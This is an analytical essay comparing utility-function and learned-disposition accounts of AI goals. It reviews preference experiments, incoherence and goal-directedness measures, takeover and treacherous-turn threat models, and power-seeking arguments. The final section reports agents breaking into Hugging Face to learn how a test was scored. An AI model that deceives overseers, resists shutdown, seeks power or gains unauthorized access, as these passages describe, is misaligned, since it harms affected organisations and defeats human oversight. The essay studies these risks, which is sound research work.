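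A model's preferences can also look different when it interacts with another player. Psychologists and economists have validated short questionnaires that measure how much people care about others' gains. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' answers to questionnaires of this kind with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

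One way to avoid this problem is to infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then calculate how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for those decisions to be the best ones. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of illness above 20 per cent, it is acting as though missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. This method separates a model's values from its beliefs, but the results may apply only to decisions like those the researchers tested.

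### Wrong goals and inconsistent mistakes

The experiments so far concern preferences between outcomes. Another approach is to examine a model's mistakes, which should be of the same sort each time if the model is pursuing the wrong goal and should vary if it has no consistent goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a standard formula from statistics to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

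Bias is the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. The paper defines a model's *incoherence* as the share of its error that comes from variance. Failures will look like the pursuit of a wrong goal if bias dominates, and more like industrial accidents if variance does.

Suppose a question has four possible answers. We can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance from the right answer:

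| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Gives all four answers equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, same wrong answer 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* argues that when AI systems behave badly, it is often because they are not consistently pursuing any goal. It builds on Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In an artificial test environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger.

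This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. They measured how well one function fits all of a model's choices, while incoherence here is the share of a model's remaining error that comes from variance. If a larger model reduces bias² from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 5, its total error falls from 20 to 6, so it is much more reliable. But its incoherence rises from 50 to 83 per cent, because bias² fell proportionally more than variance.

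The last row of the table shows why a high figure isn't necessarily reassuring. That system makes only one kind of mistake, but 90 per cent of its error counts as variance because it makes the mistake only occasionally. An AI agent that tried to disable its monitoring in one run out of ten, always in the same way, would look incoherent by this measure. Conversely, a model that had learned a false fact could appear to have a wrong goal, because it would give the same wrong answer every time.

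### Three tests of a utility function

These experiments apply three different tests. The first is whether a utility function fits a model's choices among a given set of outcomes, the second is whether it also fits the model's choices in new cases, and the third is whether it influences what the model does when it isn't asked about its preferences.

| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
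| Fit to choices | Few cycles in large models (Mazeika and colleagues); accurate predictions of held-out choices (Zhou and Ackerman) | Answers change with the format or when a neutral option is available (Khan and colleagues) |
| Extension to new cases | Gambles and open questions (Mazeika and colleagues); choices broadly follow improvements (Ajayi and colleagues) | Many improved outcomes do worse (Ajayi and colleagues); different weights in games (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*) |
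| Influence on action | Donation advice and refusals (Slama and colleagues) | No better work for preferred outcomes (Zhou and Ackerman) |

Held-out choices belong under the first test because they are new pairings of outcomes that already have a utility in the fitted function. *The Hot Mess of AI* doesn't fit neatly under any of the three tests because it measures whether a model's mistakes are consistent without first estimating what the model prefers.

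The classic argument depends most on the third test. A film critic can rank every film consistently without wanting to make one, and a language model could likewise pass the first test perfectly without ever trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. A model might also contradict itself about horses and kayaks but still pursue one aim steadily through a long task, which could be enough to make it dangerous.

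The evidence on the third test is also the most limited. Each of Zhou and Ackerman's tasks ended with a single piece of writing, so the models could not acquire resources or carry out a plan over several days. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

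## Whether the two accounts can be reconciled

Experiments on language models do not settle whether a more capable AI would work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. How much this matters depends on which conclusions about risk require a utility function, which require a fast takeoff, and which require neither.

### What each assumption is needed for

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity in AI progress. The jump explains how one AI could become far more powerful than all the others, and why people couldn't learn to make AI safe by trial and error. It also makes a *treacherous turn* more plausible, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to do as it likes. If progress were gradual, earlier, weaker systems would presumably have tried to deceive people and failed.

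A fast takeoff without a jump supports only part of this. It leaves people little time for trial and error, but one system would not necessarily dominate.

Ben Garfinkel, also at the institute, raised similar doubts in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He described a future in which AI takes over tasks a few at a time. The first system able to do everything a person can would already be far better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems would already exist. By then people would probably have seen smaller failures of the same kind. Garfinkel compared this with climate change, where years of warning haven't solved the problem but have left us much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

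Like Thorstad, he objected to predicting an AI's goals by counting the possible ones. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, because only one arrangement has them all closed, yet nobody expects airlines to fly with open windows. Predictions should be based on the process that produces the aeroplane or the AI.

Combining the two assumptions with their alternatives gives four cases:

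| | One utility function over future outcomes | Many learned dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | No second attempt. Near-miss goals are often fatal. One system dominates if its lead is large enough. There is little time for a gradual loss of control. | A second attempt only if the AI accepts correction. Near misses may be harmless or fatal. One system could dominate but might not try. There is little time for a gradual loss of control. |
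| Gradual takeoff | People can correct early failures that they notice. Near-miss goals become dangerous as AI systems gain power. One system is unlikely to dominate. Gradual loss of control is a serious danger. | People can correct early failures that they notice. Many near misses are tolerable. One system is unlikely to dominate. Gradual loss of control is still possible. |

The classic argument's full conclusion holds only if takeoff is fast and the AI has a utility function that always favours having more of something. If takeoff is fast but the AI has learned dispositions instead, much depends on whether it reliably lets people switch it off and retrain it. If it does, they get a second attempt however quickly it became powerful, but a single mistake could be irreversible if it has learned to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

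With a gradual takeoff, the important comparison is between AI systems and people, rather than between the best AI and the next best. Christiano and Grace have argued that if AI systems do most of the world's work and have the wrong values, human values could lose their influence without any one system seizing power. People might not fix the problem even while the systems were still weak, because they could see a fault without knowing how to fix it, and a weak system can be useful enough for its owners to keep using it anyway.

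*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls dangers that build up in this way accumulative and contrasts them with decisive ones. The distinction applies to narrower AI as well as to superintelligence. The argument for gradual danger may also apply to corporations, which, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out, are more competent than individuals and have aims of their own. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain why corporations haven't already caused a catastrophe.

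Garfinkel found the newer arguments more plausible than the classic ones, but in 2020 he was uncomfortable that so much money and so many careers might depend on a few blog posts. He later said he didn't think the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence was false, but he thought they were not nearly enough to establish a high level of risk. He still had a simpler worry that doesn't depend on takeoff speed or utility functions. He worried that people couldn't stop AI systems more powerful than themselves, and that it might be hard to rule out important differences between those systems' goals and ours.

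### Reflecting on a final goal

Müller and Cannon object that the classic argument relies on two different notions of intelligence. They imagine a superhuman Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and ask why it would realise this but never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this and reject it, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of cheese without concluding that it is. To an agent that cares only about winning, "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" means that killing everyone leads to fewer wins. Read this way, the sentence is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things.

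Häggström allows that a maximiser might change its goal as part of a bargain. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy a paperclip maximiser and all its paperclips, but promise to look after 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agreed to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser would accept, because accepting leads to more paperclips.

This answers Müller and Cannon for an AI with a definite final goal. When a biologist asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal, Häggström replied that an AI that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That is true by definition, so it is no evidence about whether anyone will build one. Häggström contrasts such an AI with people, who try out different aims because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A network that learned its values from human writing may be in a similar position,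 so reflection could change its values, though not necessarily for the better.

### Goals as a matter of degree

One way to combine the two accounts is to treat a utility function as a summary that fits a system more or less well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this fit. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that assuming it wants cheese predicts its moves better than guessing at random.

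They don't assume that the mouse is perfectly competent. They consider a range of imaginary mice that want cheese, each of which picks an action with a probability proportional to

exp(k × expected utility of the action)

When k is 0 the choice is random, and the larger k is, the more reliably the imaginary mouse goes for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues pick the k that best predicts the real mouse. The score for one decision between n options is then

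average log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent. The average log probability is −0.50, random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is 0.19. Other mice score as follows:

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
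| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving k gives the same predictions. Scores add up over a series of decisions, so longer tasks can provide more evidence of a goal.

The measure deals with the twitching robot by requiring the observer to choose which outcomes the utility function covers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for being directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The twitching robot would score zero if it were measured by its effect on money or power.

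They also prove a result that could help people look for long-term aims. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as strongly directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant plan before it succeeds. But the result also implies that a means can look just like a final goal.

On this approach, a language model can have many learned dispositions and still be somewhat directed towards a particular outcome. But the score applies only to the situations where someone measured it. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have scored highly for seeking coins on its training levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that examining a network's internals might eventually reveal more.

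Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that there can be no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well a chosen model fits a system. They point out that the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and that all three goals predict the same moves in the maze. They also note that the method treats one agent at a time. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

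Goals can still be useful for assessing danger. People who run a power station need to know whether an AI will try to take control of it, and a description that predicts this is valuable even if other descriptions fit equally well. The ambiguity becomes serious when the descriptions lead to different predictions about a situation nobody has tested.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The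 model seems to have been slightly drawn to keys in addition to pursuing the goal it was given, perhaps because keys usually matter in puzzles.

They could also recover a rough map from the network's activity, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. The model may therefore take a wrong turn because it has a wrong belief about where the goal is. An observer who recorded only the moves could mistake this for a lack of interest in reaching the goal.

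### Learned values that become more coherent

The two accounts could also describe different stages of the same system. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an AI might start with many separate values and end up with a few general ones. In this process, which he calls value systematisation, an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. He considers this the most plausible way for an AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

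Suppose a medical assistant has learned to correct patients' misunderstandings, to mention side effects and to admit its own mistakes. It might come to treat all three as cases of one principle, that people should believe what is true. This principle is simpler than the three habits and agrees with them in every case the developers tested. But it also applies to a patient who has asked not to hear a prognosis, and to people who aren't patients. An AI that wanted everyone to have true beliefs could spread them more effectively if it controlled the news.

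Systematisation goes further than the small corrections Grace expects from pressure towards coherence, because it can greatly extend the range of situations a value covers, even if the AI's choices in familiar situations stay the same. The danger comes more from this wider scope than from consistency, since an AI could have perfectly consistent preferences about translating documents and none about anything else.

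An AI's values could become more consistent in several ways. Developers might train models to be consistent, as Ajayi and colleagues propose. A model that reasons at length before acting might look for a principle to settle conflicts between its values, and later training might strengthen the result. An AI that helped to design its successor would have to specify what the successor should value, and a short specification would probably be more consistent than the dispositions of the AI that wrote it.

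It is less clear why an AI would have to do any of this. People often live with conflicting values and follow whichever feels stronger at the time. One reader of Ngo's essay added that many self-described strict utilitarians don't seem to have systematised their values. They can state a theory, but it competes with their other motives. A language model might likewise state a general principle without acting on it. The experiments don't settle the matter, because larger models had fewer circular preferences in one study but were not consistently more coherent in another.

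A related proposal is that the utility-function account holds only in the limit of very high capability. A beginner's chess moves are easiest to predict from habits, such as giving check whenever possible, while a grandmaster's are easier to predict by assuming the player wants to win. Perhaps AI's behavior across all its activities will likewise become easier to predict from goals than from habits as it grows more capable.

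But greater ability doesn't always make one goal fit better. The mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five may have a poor sense of smell, or it may sometimes prefer exploring to eating. A better nose would raise its score for seeking cheese in the first case but not in the second. A utility function could still describe the curious mouse, but it would have to include both exploring and eating. Tom Everitt and others have tried to separate ability from willingness by measuring what a model can do and then how much of that ability it uses for a given task. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that ability and willingness differ in language models.

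So the limit gives a reason to expect competence, but no reason to expect a single broad goal. AI could also become dangerous long before it reached any such limit, while its values were still mixed.

### Restating the argument without utility theory

Another approach leaves utility functions out of the argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that an AI trained like the most capable models of the time could learn to deceive people because deception earned higher reward. It could also form internal goals that conflict with human interests and carry over to situations unlike its training, and it could pursue those goals by gaining power. These are claims about what training produces, so evidence from real models can count for or against them.

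Carlsmith's version, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and have "strategic awareness", meaning that a system's model of the world represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a person could. It doesn't have to plan the way humans do. Carlsmith's standard is "actually this, or close enough to make no predictive difference".

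*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the steps of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build capable AI systems, and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be harder to build than systems that do. Some of the power-seeking, he argues, will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. In the review's own version, *some* capable systems will develop misaligned goals and *some* of those will seek power, which is much easier to defend than the claim that almost any goal is dangerous.

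These restatements need less theory but more evidence. Carlsmith's full argument has six premises. If each were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 26 per cent likely. At 60 per cent each, it would be less than 5 per cent likely. Reasonable people can easily disagree this much about every premise, so the restated argument supports a wide range of estimates, but rarely near-certainty.

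This proposal also keeps part of the utility-function account. The AI's goals have to persist and guide its plans across many situations, or it wouldn't hold on to power for long. But they don't have to form a single consistent ranking, and a character that likes being in control might be enough. Of the proposals for combining the accounts, this one seems the most successful, because it keeps the kind of goal-directedness that could make AI dangerous and leaves open how AI would acquire it.

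### Two reasons to reject a combined account

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects what he calls a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities begin to work in many new fields at once but the good behaviour its developers trained into it doesn't carry over. He argues that false beliefs in any field lead to errors that help correct them. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges, for example, learns that it is wrong when a bridge falls down. Nothing comparable corrects an AI's values when it enters a new field, unless people are still able to correct them.

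In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that tests on current models can't show that a method will work on a much more powerful one. Developers can test a method only on AI that is too weak to kill them, but it has to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They agree that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, and they expect training to leave strange and tangled preferences. So they accept much of the learned-values account of where an AI's values come from, but they reject the inference that a model which behaves well now will have good values later.

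This objection would be difficult to answer with any amount of evidence from weaker systems, but researchers can already test one part of it, the claim that abilities carry over to new fields better than values do. Emergent misalignment counts somewhat against this claim, since training a model on bad car-maintenance advice also changed how it answered questions about money. A disposition spread as easily as a skill, though it was a bad disposition and nobody had intended it to spread.

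Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, rejects the comparison with human evolution that is often used to support the sharp left turn. He argues that humans advanced suddenly because they began to pass on what they learned. Other animals lose most of their learning when they die, so culture let humans keep a huge amount of learning that had previously been wasted. AI developers already train their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so Pope sees no similar waste whose removal would cause a jump.

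Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose also argue that the utility-function picture is itself misleading. In their view a goal is a description of a system's behaviour, not a separate part of the network. People who hold the utility-function picture tend to imagine such a part, which training could fill with almost any goal, so a bad goal seems likely if most possible goals are bad. Pope and Belrose reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more functions fit the data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed. Yet networks usually do well on new examples of the same kind.

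They are right that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce, which was also Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows. But their comparison shows only that training favours some functions over others, not that it favours the ones developers want. The CoinRun agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and that simple rule worked on new levels of the same kind.

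### Time to notice a change in values

If an AI's values can change as it becomes more capable, the speed of takeoff affects whether anyone will notice the change. Suppose researchers need three months to investigate a model's values thoroughly. If capability doubles every year, by the time they finish, the newest model will be about 1.2 times as capable as the one they studied. If it doubles every month, the newest model will be eight times as capable, and their findings may no longer apply to it.

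The number of model generations matters as well as the time. If values shift mainly when developers train a new model, they could shift as much over twenty generations whether those take two years or twenty, but the faster takeoff would leave people a tenth as long to examine each model. An AI company could partly make up for this by using AI to investigate its models, but it would then rely on systems whose own values might have shifted.

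Even in a slow takeoff, people might not notice that models are becoming less honest. Each model might be only slightly less honest than the last, so developers who compared each one only with its predecessor could approve them all. Keeping the same tests and comparing new models with much older ones would help, unless the models learned to recognise the tests.

The two assumptions of the classic argument are therefore less independent than the four cases in the table suggest. A gradual takeoff could become fast while a system's values broadened, and AI that did most of the research could contribute to both changes. A project could then move from the bottom right cell to the top left without anyone planning it.

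### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because the agents did something their developers hadn't asked for. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

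On the utility-function account, the agents wanted a high score and broke in to help them get one. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it requires no hostility towards Hugging Face. But an agent interested only in its score would presumably have looked for the answers first. A defender of the account could reply that knowing how the scoring works is more useful than having the answers to particular questions, because it helps with every task.

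On the learned-values account, training had strengthened habits such as getting around obstacles and finding out how a check works. A cybersecurity test would bring out these habits, and messages from other agents would have encouraged them further. On the persona account, the agents may have been playing competitors in a hacking contest. This better explains their interest in the scoring, and perhaps why about 500 agents didn't join in. But people could have used the persona account to explain the opposite result too, by saying that training had produced a character who respects other people's property.

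Further experiments could help separate these explanations. If such agents learned that their scores no longer counted, those that wanted only a high score would have no reason to continue, while those acting from habit might carry on. Researchers could also tell the agents exactly how the scoring worked and see whether they still tried to gain access.

Looking for the goal inside each agent may be a mistake, because a group can pursue an aim that few of its members would have pursued alone. Measuring the agents separately could miss that aim. Rajcic and Søgaard's difficulty with two mice is much greater with 700 agents that message one another.

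The restated argument for risk doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The agents were capable, they planned, and they gained unauthorized access because it was useful for something they were trying to do. The incident is weaker evidence about the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, since finding out how a test works is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

Developers got a second attempt, as Garfinkel would expect when progress is gradual. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A takeoff that Bostrom would define as fast could have been over by then.
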